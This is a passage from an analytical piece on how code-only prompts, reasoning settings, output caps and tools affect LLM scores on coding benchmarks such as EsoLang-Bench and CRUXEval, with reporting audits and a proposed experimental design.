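GPT-5.4 was in the stage-only condition, so it could plan a Brainfuck program before writing the first symbol. The code-only sentence alone is therefore unlikely to explain 78 failures out of 80. This is less clear for Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, because the paper does not give their reasoning settings.

The planner strategy allowed some visible reasoning. In one call, a model wrote a numbered algorithm in pseudocode. In another, a model translated it under the instruction "Output only the program, no explanations." GPT-5.4 still solved only 4 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. But the planner had to write an algorithm that could be translated into any language, and the Python scores show that the models already had the algorithms. They lacked a plan for Brainfuck itself, such as which cell holds which digit, and the code-only rule still applied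 to the step where that planning would have helped.

The critic strategy comes closer to testing the effect of prose. After a failed attempt, the critic gave concise prose advice about the esoteric program and its errors, but wrote no code. Across models and languages, this did no better than feeding back the test results alone (p = 0.803). The comparison doesn't test whether a model would do better if it could explain its plan before the first attempt.

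Sharma and Chopra write that the test cases never enter the prompt, but the feedback in these strategies contained the input and expected output of all six tests, and the planner's template has a slot for them too. The models therefore failed even when they could see the tests.

Whitespace was the only language in which no model solved any problems. To test whether the prompt was the cause, Sharma and Chopra told the models to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models still produced code fences, English introductions and programs with some visible characters. This test made the output rule stricter, so it can't show what happens when a model is free to write a plan.

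Some of the Whitespace failures may have been caused by the format of the reply. According to the error analysis, the interpreter rejected any program with a visible character, so a reply with an English introduction would fail. Another appendix says Whitespace ignores visible characters, which is how the language normally works. Even if the interpreter did ignore them, the spaces between the English words would still count as commands.

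The results of the three-example strategy also suggest a problem with the output. The paper says that the examples reveal no solutions to evaluation problems, but the three examples it lists for Whitespace are benchmark problems. If those problems stayed in the test, a model could have scored 3.8 percent by copying the programs in its prompt, yet every model scored zero. Since copying a program requires no plan, it is more likely that models had difficulty reproducing a long run of invisible characters and that the pipeline mishandled them.

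### No counts of reasoning tokens or cut-off replies

Sharma and Chopra chose the 32,000-token cap so that long programs would fit in one reply. On most services, reasoning tokens also count towards such a cap. A model at its highest effort could use all 32,000 tokens planning a hard Brainfuck program and return an incomplete program or nothing.

EsoLang-Bench does not report how often this happened, and it gives no counts of reasoning tokens or truncated replies. Its error analysis sorts failures only into programs that didn't parse, crashed or gave the wrong output. Truncation would be easy to miss in those categories. For example, an empty Brainfuck program is valid and prints nothing, so a harness would probably record an empty reply as wrong output.

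Two appendices address likely objections, but neither settles this one. According to the reproducibility statement, the harness, prompts and tests are public, and the release will also include every raw reply, which would let someone check for cut-off answers. Requests that still failed after three retries were counted as wrong answers, but the statement doesn't give the number of such requests.

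In its other appendix, EsoLang-Bench argues that the difficulty of the languages alone can't explain the collapse, since AI systems have solved Olympiad problems and improved known algorithms. But several of its examples, such as Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, generate many candidates and test them automatically, which makes them much more like a coding agent than a single code-only reply. In the same appendix, EsoLang-Bench attributes the low scores mainly to the scarcity of esoteric code in training data, although it concedes that only a controlled experiment could establish the cause. In the main text, it gives more weight to the awkward design of the languages.

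### The same problems with an interpreter

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six coding agents on the problems, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems for a language in one session, with a shell, a file editor and unlimited runs of the interpreter. The agent could submit up to three programs per problem, and the prompt contained no code-only rule.

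| Agent | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3% | 13.8% | 88.8% | 21.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 81.3% | 7.5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 2.5% | 11.3% |

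GPT-5.4 missed one problem out of 320. The score for each of the 24 combinations of agent and language varied by at most two problems across three sessions. The agent program made little difference. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems in Brainfuck and 78 in Befunge-98 when it ran in OpenCode instead of OpenAI's Codex.

Memorisation of the benchmark is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 five days before the first version of EsoLang-Bench appeared. The tests were public by June, so an agent with internet access could have found them. But the prompt forbade hardcoded outputs, and the programs shown in the study do the arithmetic digit by digit.

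The strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. They wrote generators, which are programs in an ordinary language that print a program in the esoteric one. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. A generator for Brainfuck might contain a function like this:

```python
def move_to(cell):
    global position
    step = cell - position
    code.append(">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step)
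    position = cell
```

The agent can then refer to a cell by name or number, and Python calculates how many arrows to print. Functions for copying a cell or adding two digits build on this one, and the agent can reuse them in later problems.

Claude Opus 4.6 adopted the method on the fourth problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. It first submitted a handwritten 1,884-character program, which failed. It then wrote a Python library that printed a 24,500-character program, which passed all six tests. Writing a program that long directly could use up much of a 32,000-token reply, though a token can cover several repeated symbols and shorter solutions may exist.

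### What happened without generators

To test how much generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write the esoteric code directly. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 problems to 29, a drop of 62.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 64 to 27. Both also solved far fewer problems on Befunge-98, though the paper shows those results only in a chart. For GPT-5.4, generators in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as those in Python, so the benefit doesn't depend on one familiar language.

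The paper says everything else stayed the same in this experiment, but an appendix explains that the agents also lost access to the shell, which they had used to run the interpreter in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain how the agents tested programs without it. If they could test less, the 62.5 points include the effect of the reduced testing as well as the loss of generators.

Without the generators and the shell, GPT-5.4 still solved 29 problems, far more than the 2 it solved in a single code-only reply or the 5 it solved with test results fed back. The full agent solved 77 more problems than the single reply, and it lost 50 of those 77 without these tools. The other 27 reflect the remaining differences between the set-ups, of which the code-only sentence is only one. This split is rough because the changes could reinforce each other. For example, an agent that can explain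 its plans might also write better generators.

The weaker agents provide evidence that lifting the ban is not enough by itself. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 could explain as much as they liked and run their programs, yet none solved more than 5 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. (The study's name for the last of these is uncertain, since its settings list the model as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of an earlier Moonshot model.)

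Describing the generator strategy in the prompt didn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. When Sharma and colleagues also provided a library of working helper functions, which contained no solutions to benchmark problems, the two models solved 64 and 53. Their main obstacle seems to have been building reliable tools rather than thinking of the strategy. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 problems even with the library.

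Whitespace changed most, from the hardest language to the easiest, but it isn't clear why, because Sharma and colleagues give conflicting accounts. In the paper's appendix, they write that Whitespace programs have to come from a generator, and they describe one that Claude Opus 4.6 built before its first problem. A generator would explain the reversal, because it can print exact sequences of invisible characters. On the project page, however, they write that the agents solved Whitespace without generators and that forbidding generators made little difference.

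### Everything that changed

For GPT-5.4, the two studies differ in at least these ways:

| | Single code-only reply | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Esoteric code only | Explanations allowed; only the submitted file counts |
| Generators | Not possible | Allowed |
| Tools | None | Shell, file editor and unlimited interpreter runs |
| Scored attempts | One | Up to three |
| Memory | Each problem separate | One session, with files kept from earlier problems |
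| Output cap | 32,000 tokens in total | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Language guide | Rules, examples and common errors | A different guide, with ready-made patterns and warnings |
| Other instructions | None on testing | Test thoroughly and use all three submissions if needed; Codex adds its own system prompt |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.2 | Codex's default settings |
| Service | OpenRouter, which resells access to many models | OpenAI's own service |

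Some less obvious changes could matter. The June guide to Brainfuck warns that numbers arrive as characters and calls forgetting this the most common mistake. The earlier guide explains that input is a stream of bytes but has no such warning.

The interpreters may differ too. The first study stopped a Befunge-98 program after 200,000 steps, while the second allowed ten million, so a slow but correct program could fail in the first study and pass in the second. One sample Shakespeare solution in *EsoLang-Bench* includes the line "You are 72.", which the June guide lists as invalid.

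Access to an interpreter doesn't explain the whole jump. The *EsoLang-Bench* website, which shows the March results, reports that Codex solved 13.8 percent of the Brainfuck problems with an interpreter. That was the highest score in any language at the time, but far below the 98.8 percent in June. The website doesn't specify which model Codex used or whether it could write generators, and the May revision omits these results.

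In May, Sharma and Chopra wrote that the very small gain from adding solved examples reflected a "real capability ceiling". If they meant a fixed limit on what GPT-5.4 can do with these languages, the June result refutes it. The languages were just as rare in June, so scarce training data can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-5.4 may still be limited in writing Brainfuck directly in one reply, without running it. The single-reply score measured roughly that ability, along with the model's ability to follow the output format and finish within the cap.

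### Criticism and related evidence

*EsoLang-Bench* has changed its framing since the first version. Its abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference said that high scores on standard benchmarks "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning". It compared models' scores in esoteric languages with the 85 to 95 percent they reach on standard benchmarks, which contain different problems. The May revision made a fairer comparison by running the same 80 problems in Python, and it focuses mainly on unfamiliar languages instead of memorisation.

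Programmers who discussed the March version online raised other objections. Some argued that esoteric languages are hard for people too, and that a practical but unpopular language such as Ada would be a fairer test. Others suspected that models split esoteric code into awkward tokens. One predicted that Codex would do much better if it first built a translator from a small subset of Python to Brainfuck, but wondered whether this would count as cheating. The strongest agents in the June study did something very similar without being told to.

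*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* found the same habit in more common languages. It tested five models in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and agents sometimes avoided an unfamiliar language by writing a prototype in Python first. They also planned solutions in code comments, which the EsoLang-Bench prompt forbids. This study did not retest EsoLang-Bench, and the June study shares two authors with the original. Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun that changes only the code-only sentence.

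### The missing run

Such a rerun would give GPT-5.4 the same problems, language guide, reasoning effort and output cap, and would allow one reply and no tools. Both prompts would tell the model to put its program between two marker lines, as in the NIST pilot. One prompt would forbid any other text, and the other would allow an explanation before the first marker. The harness would record reasoning tokens and truncated replies.

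GPT-5.4 solved only 2 Brainfuck problems with the code-only prompt, so even a modest effect from a freer prompt would be visible. If it still solved those 2 with the freer prompt, it would need to solve 6 more for a significant difference in McNemar's test, the paired test described earlier. The gain may well be smaller, because GPT-5.4 could already plan in its reasoning stage. A model with reasoning switched off might gain more.

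The original sentence both bans explanations and requires the model to write in the esoteric language. Another condition could separate these restrictions by letting the model return only a Python program, which the harness would run once to produce the Brainfuck program. If GPT-5.4 then solved many more problems, the language requirement would have lowered its score more than the ban on explanations.

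## Why do evaluators use such prompts, and why do reports leave them out?

EsoLang-Bench publishes its prompt, which bans explanations because they could change the program itself. That reason is weaker for Python. Evaluators may also use a code-only prompt to save money, keep an older format, treat all models alike, or measure what a model can do without written reasoning. Most of these aims don't require a ban on explanations, and readers can't always tell whether a prompt included one.

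### Extracting the answer

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models understand Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In one task the model predicts what a function returns, and in the other it finds an input that produces a given output. The model doesn't write a program, but evaluators still have to extract its answer from the response, as they do in code generation. The output-prediction prompt ends mid-line, as in `assert f(17) ==`, and the model has to supply the missing value, so an explanation there would break the line.

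Phind v2, a coding model based on Code Llama, often wrote an explanation before its answer anyway. Gu and colleagues gave it a separate prompt that showed a solved example, banned extra information and asked for the comment "# done" after the answer. This stopped the explanations, which solved the parsing problem. They didn't test Phind with chain of thought, so the ban's effect on its score is unknown.

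The same study contains a format that avoids the problem. In the chain-of-thought prompts, the model reasons first and then puts its answer between two tags, so a parser can ignore the rest. Pass@1 was as follows:

| Model | Output prediction, answer at once | Output prediction, reasoning first | Input prediction, answer at once | Input prediction, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 38.4% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 39.1% |
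| Code Llama 34B | 41.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 49.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 67.1% | 74.8% |

In output prediction, GPT-4 led Code Llama 34B by 22 points when both had to answer immediately and by 36 points when both could reason first. The effect on writing programs is probably smaller, because a programmer can often write a function without tracing what it returns for a particular input.

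For code, the equivalent is to let the model write freely and run only the last code block in its reply. A short function is enough to find it:

```python
import re

FENCE = "`" * 3

def last_block(reply):
    blocks = re.findall(FENCE + r"\w*\n(.*?)" + FENCE, reply, re.DOTALL)
    return blocks[-1] if blocks else None
```

The prompt then only has to ask that the finished program be in the last block. A model can break this rule by ending with a usage example, just as it can break a code-only rule by opening with a friendly sentence. The main drawback is that explanations make replies longer. If a reply reaches the output cap before the block closes, the function finds no program, so an evaluator who allows explanations may also need to raise the cap.

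The need to extract answers is a better reason for restricting base models, which may ignore a request for a particular format. Gu and colleagues found that many models' answers were hard to parse until the prompt included solved examples. But examples that contain only answers also discourage reasoning, so a prompt can suppress reasoning without forbidding it. Although the input-prediction prompt for models outside the GPT family includes the sentence "Think step by step before arriving at an answer," its two examples go straight to the answer, and it ends with an opening answer tag, which forces the model to start with its answer. Searching prompts for "step by step" would therefore misclassify this one as encouraging reasoning.

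### Cost and habit

Shorter replies cost less, which matters when an evaluator samples many answers. Gu and colleagues took 100 samples per function from each open model, or 80,000 answers per task, so 100 extra tokens per answer would have added 8 million tokens per task. With one program per problem, the saving is trivial, since 100 extra tokens per answer would add only about 16,000 tokens on HumanEval.

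A code-only prompt does not reduce the main cost of running a reasoning model, which is the reasoning stage. An evaluator who wants to reduce that cost has to change the reasoning setting.

Habit may explain these prompts better than cost does. The HumanEval format suits base models, which continue a file from a function header. Evaluators could keep that format for chat models by prompting them to behave like base models. The *CRUXEval* prompt for GPT models does this by asking for "the completion of the last line" and adding "Do NOT output any additional information." Developers of later benchmarks can copy such a sentence with the rest of a template, even if their own harness doesn't need it. Nobody seems to have traced how these sentences spread, so this explanation is based on similarities between prompts.

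A single study can also use different conventions. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* examines whether training on long mathematical reasoning also improves other skills. It asks models to reason step by step in mathematics, on the science test GPQA Diamond and on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. The coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, is the only one of its five reasoning benchmarks without this request.

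Leaving out a request to reason could affect the measured benefit of training. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 37.5 percent on LiveCodeBench before training and 55.1 percent afterwards, while its average reply grew from about 800 to 12,600 tokens. The trained model clearly reasoned without being asked. If a request to reason would have raised the untrained model's score, part of the 17.6-point gain comes from leaving it out. The effect may be small, since the untrained model's replies were almost as long on LiveCodeBench as on MMLU-Pro, where the prompt did ask for reasoning. Testing the untrained model with the request added would show how large the effect is.

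### One prompt for every model

A fixed prompt stops evaluators from tailoring the wording to a model they favour and lets other people repeat the test on new models. Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, surveyed researchers who review for the three leading software-engineering conferences. One of them wrote, "Overfitting of prompts to specific LLMs is starting to be a big issue."

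Comparisons under a single set-up are also uncommon. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that only 8 of the teams behind them had rerun the competing models under one set-up. When developers copy a competitor's published score, the scores in their table may come from different prompts. An evaluator who gives every model the same code-only prompt at least avoids that problem.

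But the same wording doesn't restrict all models equally. A model without a reasoning stage loses more opportunity to plan than a model with one, and the comment ban that Pan and colleagues tested hurt performance in only some models.

Gu and colleagues did not give every model the same prompt. Prompts with solved examples made most models' answers easier to parse but lowered the GPT models' scores on a sample of the benchmark, so they gave the GPT models prompts without examples. Apart from making answers parsable, they did not tune the prompts to particular models. The models in the results table were therefore tested with different wording.

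Evaluators can give every model the same prompt without demanding only code. The prompt could permit an explanation and ask for the program in the last code block. This would be just as easy to repeat and just as hard to tune in favour of one model. It would help models that plan without being asked, but their users would normally get the same benefit.

### When the restriction is the purpose

Some evaluators want to know what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. This matters for tools that complete code while a programmer types, because they have to insert only code, and do it quickly. Researchers may also want to know how much a model can work out internally before it writes the first token. Scores with and without written reasoning, as in *CRUXEval*, are especially useful because they also show how much the model gains from writing out its reasoning.

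A code-only prompt serves this purpose only if the model has no reasoning stage or has it turned off. Even then, the evaluator has to check the replies for plans written in code comments.

Other evaluators want to know the most a model can do, so they study elicitation, the choice of prompt, settings, tools and budget used to draw out a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) summarises work by three organisations that test AI systems for dangerous abilities. Apollo Research observed that models which fail with a plain prompt and no tools often succeed with better elicitation. METR found in 2024 that elicitation mattered more than the model version on certain agent tasks. The UK AI Security Institute treats any single benchmark result as a snapshot. If these evaluators ban written reasoning unnecessarily, they risk judging a capable model to be safe.

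### How the choice disappears from view

Some evaluators never publish their prompt, so nobody can check whether it banned explanations. Others publish it where few readers look and report the result without it. Anyone can check those prompts, but a person who sees only the headline score won't know there is a reason to.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, belong to the second group because their prompt templates appear in appendices. The *Step 3.5 Flash* appendix also gives the number of solved examples and the models used as judges.

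Even when a paper documents a result carefully, someone repeating it can leave out the prompting conditions. The abstract of *CRUXEval* gives GPT-4's output-prediction score as 81 percent and mentions chain of thought. The introduction gives it as 63 percent, without mentioning the prompt. A later paper could cite either number as "GPT-4's score on CRUXEval".

Another weakness of a prompt in a code repository is that the code may not match the paper's description. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, therefore records separately what each benchmark's documentation states and what its released code does. Where the two conflict or leave gaps, it also records which option its own harness uses.

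Evaluators can also inherit a prompt without examining it. The prompt depends on the harness and its version, so readers can't identify it from a paper that says only that the model ran on a named benchmark. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report in *Every Eval Ever* that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, because the harnesses differed. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes a similar problem called "harness drift", in which two papers report scores on the same benchmark with different agent programs and neither specifies which one it used.

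Reports can leave out the reasoning effort level in the same way. An evaluator who doesn't choose a level gets the provider's default, which can differ between products and change over time. For example, the year-old release of Claude Code that Liu and Han tested did not turn thinking on by default. Jin and colleagues included GPT-5 in their comparison of prompts but did not report its reasoning setting. A reader could sometimes work out the default from the date of the test, but Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 5 percent of coding papers give that date, compared with 28 percent of medical papers.

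Leaderboards leave out even more detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compared results from several organisations and found two MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9 and 61.8 percent. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. For GPT-5, published scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent. Reuel and colleagues think differences in set-up are the likely cause.

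### How often do papers give the prompt?

Three audits from 2026 measured how often researchers report related details. Korn and colleagues read 286 papers from the three software-engineering conferences. They screened candidate papers with a prompt that demanded "exactly one word" and no explanation, and they published that prompt in full. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract settings from papers that test AI systems in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in a database of published results.

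| Audit | What it looked for | Share that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Korn and colleagues | Prompts word for word | 69.6% of papers |
| Korn and colleagues | Exact model version | 16.4% of papers |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Prompting strategy | 71.9% of full texts |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Reasoning on or off, for models that offer it | 21.2% of full texts |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | Reasoning on or off, for models that offer it | 2.2% of abstracts |
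| Reuel and colleagues | Output cap | 4.4% of results |
| Reuel and colleagues | Temperature | 6.1% of results |

Most software-engineering papers do give their prompts, which is better than in some other fields. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, who found exact prompts in only 49.1 percent of 159 papers from leading medical journals. Papers report reasoning settings much less often than prompts. Only 111 of the 524 full texts on models with such a setting stated whether reasoning was on.

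The 71.9 percent for prompting strategy can include papers that don't reveal whether the prompt bans explanations, because a paper can name its strategy as "zero-shot", which means only that the prompt contains no solved examples. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 1.2 percent of papers overall, and 2.4 percent of those on coding, disclosed every setting relevant to their model. The overall rate rose from 0.6 percent for papers published in 2023 to 3.0 percent for those from 2026.

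The figures from Reuel and colleagues need more caution. Their database draws partly on leaderboards, so a setting can be missing there even though the evaluator published it elsewhere. They found that 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one field needed to repeat the test, but the required fields are temperature and the output cap, plus two more for agent benchmarks, so the percentage doesn't measure how often prompts or reasoning settings are missing. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported a result, the outside parties' entries contained on average 16.6 percent of the basic fields, and the developers' entries contained none.

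None of these audits counts code-only prompts, and no such count seems to exist. The claim that reports often omit these prompts is therefore based on examples and on how often reports include related details.

Korn and colleagues suggest that papers omit prompts because conferences limit page counts and because many researchers regard the wording as an implementation detail, not as part of the method. Reviewers also disagree about its importance. Among 89 experienced reviewers in the survey, 69 percent considered the exact prompt essential, so an author may well get reviewers who don't ask for it. Many of the papers that Korn and colleagues read were probably written by mid-2024, before reasoning settings were available. Gringras and Salahshoor found almost no reporting of these settings in older papers and much more in 2025 and 2026, so some of the gap in reporting may reflect how recently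 the settings appeared.

### What reporting standards ask for

Several guidelines now cover parts of the problem. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to publish all their prompts as supplementary material, include representative examples in the paper, and specify whether they reused prompts across models and configurations. If researchers follow these rules, readers can easily find an instruction to return only code. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that measure what AI systems can do. It covers reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, and the date of the test.

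General checklists can miss the reasoning setting. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) includes a completed GUIDE-LLM checklist, which was introduced in 2026 and has 14 core items, including prompt text, system instructions and settings. The settings entry lists temperature, token limits, the random seed and the number of runs, but not a reasoning setting. Researchers could fill in the same item for a coding study without stating whether the model reasoned before answering.

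Batzner and colleagues address the problem with a shared file format for results, which has fields for generation settings and records unknown values as missing instead of assuming a default. An optional companion file can hold every prompt and reply, so a reader could check what the model wrote before its code. Reuel and colleagues build on these records and turn gaps in them into plain warnings for readers without technical training, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

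Even when a report publishes more details, its headline score can still appear without them. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with an invented medical study whose abstract claims that language models fail at diagnosis but omits the qualifier "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search." A coding benchmark could put a label such as "one code-only reply, reasoning off, no tools" in the heading of a results column.

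## How can an evaluator separate the prompt's effect from the model's ability?

A label such as "one code-only reply, reasoning off, no tools" describes a test's conditions, but not how much they changed the score. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the same problems under other conditions. Most of the studies described so far varied either the prompt or the reasoning setting. An experiment that varies both shows how each affects the score and whether one can make up for the other.

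### Eight conditions

Suppose an evaluator has 400 programming problems and a model that can run with its reasoning stage on or off. In each setting, the model gets every problem with four different answer instructions, which makes eight conditions. All the prompts contain the problem and the sentence "Put the finished program in the last code block." They differ only in what follows:

| Answer instruction | Added sentence |
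|---|---|
| Direct prompting | None |
| Code-only prompt | "Write nothing outside the code block." |
| No-reasoning instruction | "Do not reason step by step before writing the program." |
| Request to reason | "Reason step by step before writing the program." |

The evaluator keeps the problems, tests, tools, time limits and extraction code the same throughout. The reasoning setting is changed through the chat template or the provider's interface, never through the wording of the prompt. The code-only sentence still allows comments, so a fifth instruction could ban them.

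Cheng and Mastropaolo ran a similar experiment on a larger scale, with 360 configurations of model, system prompt, prompting strategy, language and sampling method. Their prompts build on each other, and the fourth adds only a rule to think step by step in private, so comparing it with the third isolates the effect of that one sentence. They found that more detailed prompts did not steadily improve correctness and that Java scores were more sensitive to the system prompt than Python scores, so a result from one language may not hold in another. They did not test a ban on reasoning or vary a reasoning setting.

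Invented scores for four of the eight conditions show what the full design adds:

| | Code-only prompt | Direct prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning off** | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| **Reasoning on** | 74% | 75% | 1 point |

Here the code-only prompt lowers the model's score by 8 points without its reasoning stage and by only 1 point with it, which suggests that the stage largely replaces the planning that the prompt rules out. The reasoning stage adds 19 points with the code-only prompt and 12 with direct prompting. An evaluator who tested only one row or one column would miss this interaction.

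Some models can't be tested in every condition of the design. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash because Gemini 3.1 Pro did not offer a "minimal" reasoning level. The study also found that providers' settings are not fully comparable, since Anthropic's was a token budget, OpenAI and Google offered levels, and Together AI had an on/off switch. If a model's lowest level is "minimal" or "low", the evaluator should use that label for the condition instead of "off".

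### Two token budgets

The evaluator should run the experiment twice, once with an output cap high enough for almost every answer to finish and once with the same total number of tokens for each condition. The first run shows what the model can do in each condition when length is not an obstacle. The second shows which condition performs best on a fixed token budget, which matters to anyone who pays by the token.

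The two budgets can give opposite results. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K. With a cap of 512 tokens for reasoning and answer together, the model solved 93.1 percent with reasoning off and 56.9 percent with it on. Only 37.4 percent of the answers with reasoning on finished within the cap. The model got 99.0 percent of those right, compared with 31.8 percent of the truncated ones, from which the harness tried to recover a number:

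$$0.374 \times 99.0 + 0.626 \times 31.8 = 56.9$$

With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the two settings produced equal scores, so truncation explains most of the result at 512 tokens. The 99.0 percent also doesn't show what the model would score without a token limit, because the problems it finishes quickly are probably the easier ones. Truncation could affect code scores more, since a harness can sometimes find the right number in an unfinished calculation but can rarely run an unfinished program.

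A token cap that suits one model may be too low for another. At a cap of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B still scored lower with reasoning on (87.5 percent) than with it off (98.0 percent). A short pilot for each model would show whether the cap is high enough.

Two settings with the same token cap can use different numbers of tokens. With a 512-token cap, Qwen3-8B used an average of 152 tokens with reasoning off and 460 with it on. Ma and colleagues came closer to equal use by running their model without its reasoning stage, then capping the reasoning condition slightly below the average length of those answers. When the model reached the cap on a coding task, the harness added an opening code fence. An evaluator should record which replies received this forced start.

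Code-only answers can be so short that limiting other answers to the same length would leave almost no room for reasoning. It is therefore better to test several token budgets, such as 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, and report the number of tokens used alongside each score.

### What to log

A failed test doesn't reveal whether the model wrote a wrong program or the harness never received the right one. Six records help to distinguish these cases:

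| Record | What it reveals about a failure |
|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | A count close to the cap suggests that the model ran out of room before writing its program. A count of zero helps confirm that the stage was off. |
| Visible tokens | An empty answer points to the budget or the service. A long one with reasoning off suggests that the model reasoned in its answer. |
| Comments | A correct plan above faulty code points to a programming error. Comments also show whether the model planned despite a code-only prompt. |
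| Truncation | An unfinished program may look like a syntax error, but the cause is the output cap. |
| Extraction failures | A correct program in the wrong block, or without a code fence, is a formatting failure. |
| Compliance | If the model ignored the instruction, its score doesn't measure the effect of obeying it. A correct program that fails only because of extra text is a formatting failure. |

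The evaluator can sort failures by checking whether the answer was complete, the harness found a program, the program parsed, and it passed the tests. A complete, correctly extracted program that gives wrong output is a programming failure. Syntax errors need a closer look because they can come from the model's own mistakes, the output cap cutting off the answer, or stray text in the extracted program.

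An evaluator can quickly check for formatting errors by running a second, more lenient extractor on the saved replies. Suppose the model, with reasoning off, solves 220 of the 400 problems with the code-only prompt and 252 with direct prompting. If the lenient extractor recovers 25 correct programs from the code-only replies, perhaps because the model left out the code fence, and one from the direct replies, the totals become 245 and 253. The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 2, so most of it came from formatting.

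METR's guidelines (2024) similarly distinguish "spurious" failures from real ones. Evaluators may repair spurious failures, for instance by fixing the cause and running the task again. They should try to reduce real failures on a separate development set, but must not correct those that remain in the final test.

The main comparison should count every reply under the prompt the model received, even if the reply broke a code-only instruction. A model may break that instruction more often on hard problems, and dropping those replies would then make the prompt look better than it is. When the reasoning stage is on, the reasoning-token count shows whether the model obeyed the no-reasoning instruction.

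### The same gap, two levels of evidence

Assume now that formatting isn't the problem and the totals of 220 and 252 are correct. The gap is 32 problems, or 8 percentage points, but how strong the evidence is depends on which problems the model solved under each prompt. Both of these patterns fit the totals:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with both prompts | 200 | 136 |
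| Solved only with the code-only prompt | 20 | 84 |
| Solved only with direct prompting | 52 | 116 |
| Solved with neither | 128 | 64 |

McNemar's test uses only the two middle rows. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which applies the test to two ways of scoring the same model, explains that problems with the same result both times carry no information about a difference. If b and c are the numbers solved under only one of the two prompts, the version with continuity correction is

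$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

The subtraction of 1 makes the test slightly more cautious, because it compares whole-number counts with a smooth curve. The two patterns give

$$\frac{(|20-52|-1)^2}{72} = 13.3 \qquad \frac{(|84-116|-1)^2}{200} = 4.8$$

The corresponding p-values are about 0.0003 and 0.03. A p-value is the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed if the prompt made no difference.

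If the prompt made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either prompt, like a coin toss. The typical imbalance would grow with the square root of the number of disagreements, from about 8.5 for 72 to 14 for 200, so an imbalance of 32 is far more surprising with 72. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 3.9 to 12.1 points with 72 disagreements and from 1.1 to 14.9 with 200.

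Two hundred disagreements would also be a warning sign. These totals would produce about 195 disagreements if solving a problem with one prompt had no bearing on solving it with the other. Some problems are normally harder than others under any prompt, which should make disagreements less frequent, so the evaluator should check for heavy random variation or a mistake in matching the results.

Comparing eight conditions with one another involves 28 pairs, so one or two would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if no condition differed from any other. A simple correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The p-value from 72 disagreements stays below 0.05 when multiplied by 28, whereas the one from 200 disagreements rises above 0.05 when multiplied by only two. Evaluators can reduce this correction by choosing one main comparison before they see the results.

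### Why one answer per problem is not enough

If a model solves a problem half the time, two runs with the same prompt will give different results on that problem half the time. The evaluator should therefore run each prompt at least twice. If two runs with the same code-only prompt disagree on 60 problems, most of the 72 disagreements between the prompts may be due to chance, but chance would not explain the 52 to 20 split in favour of direct prompting.

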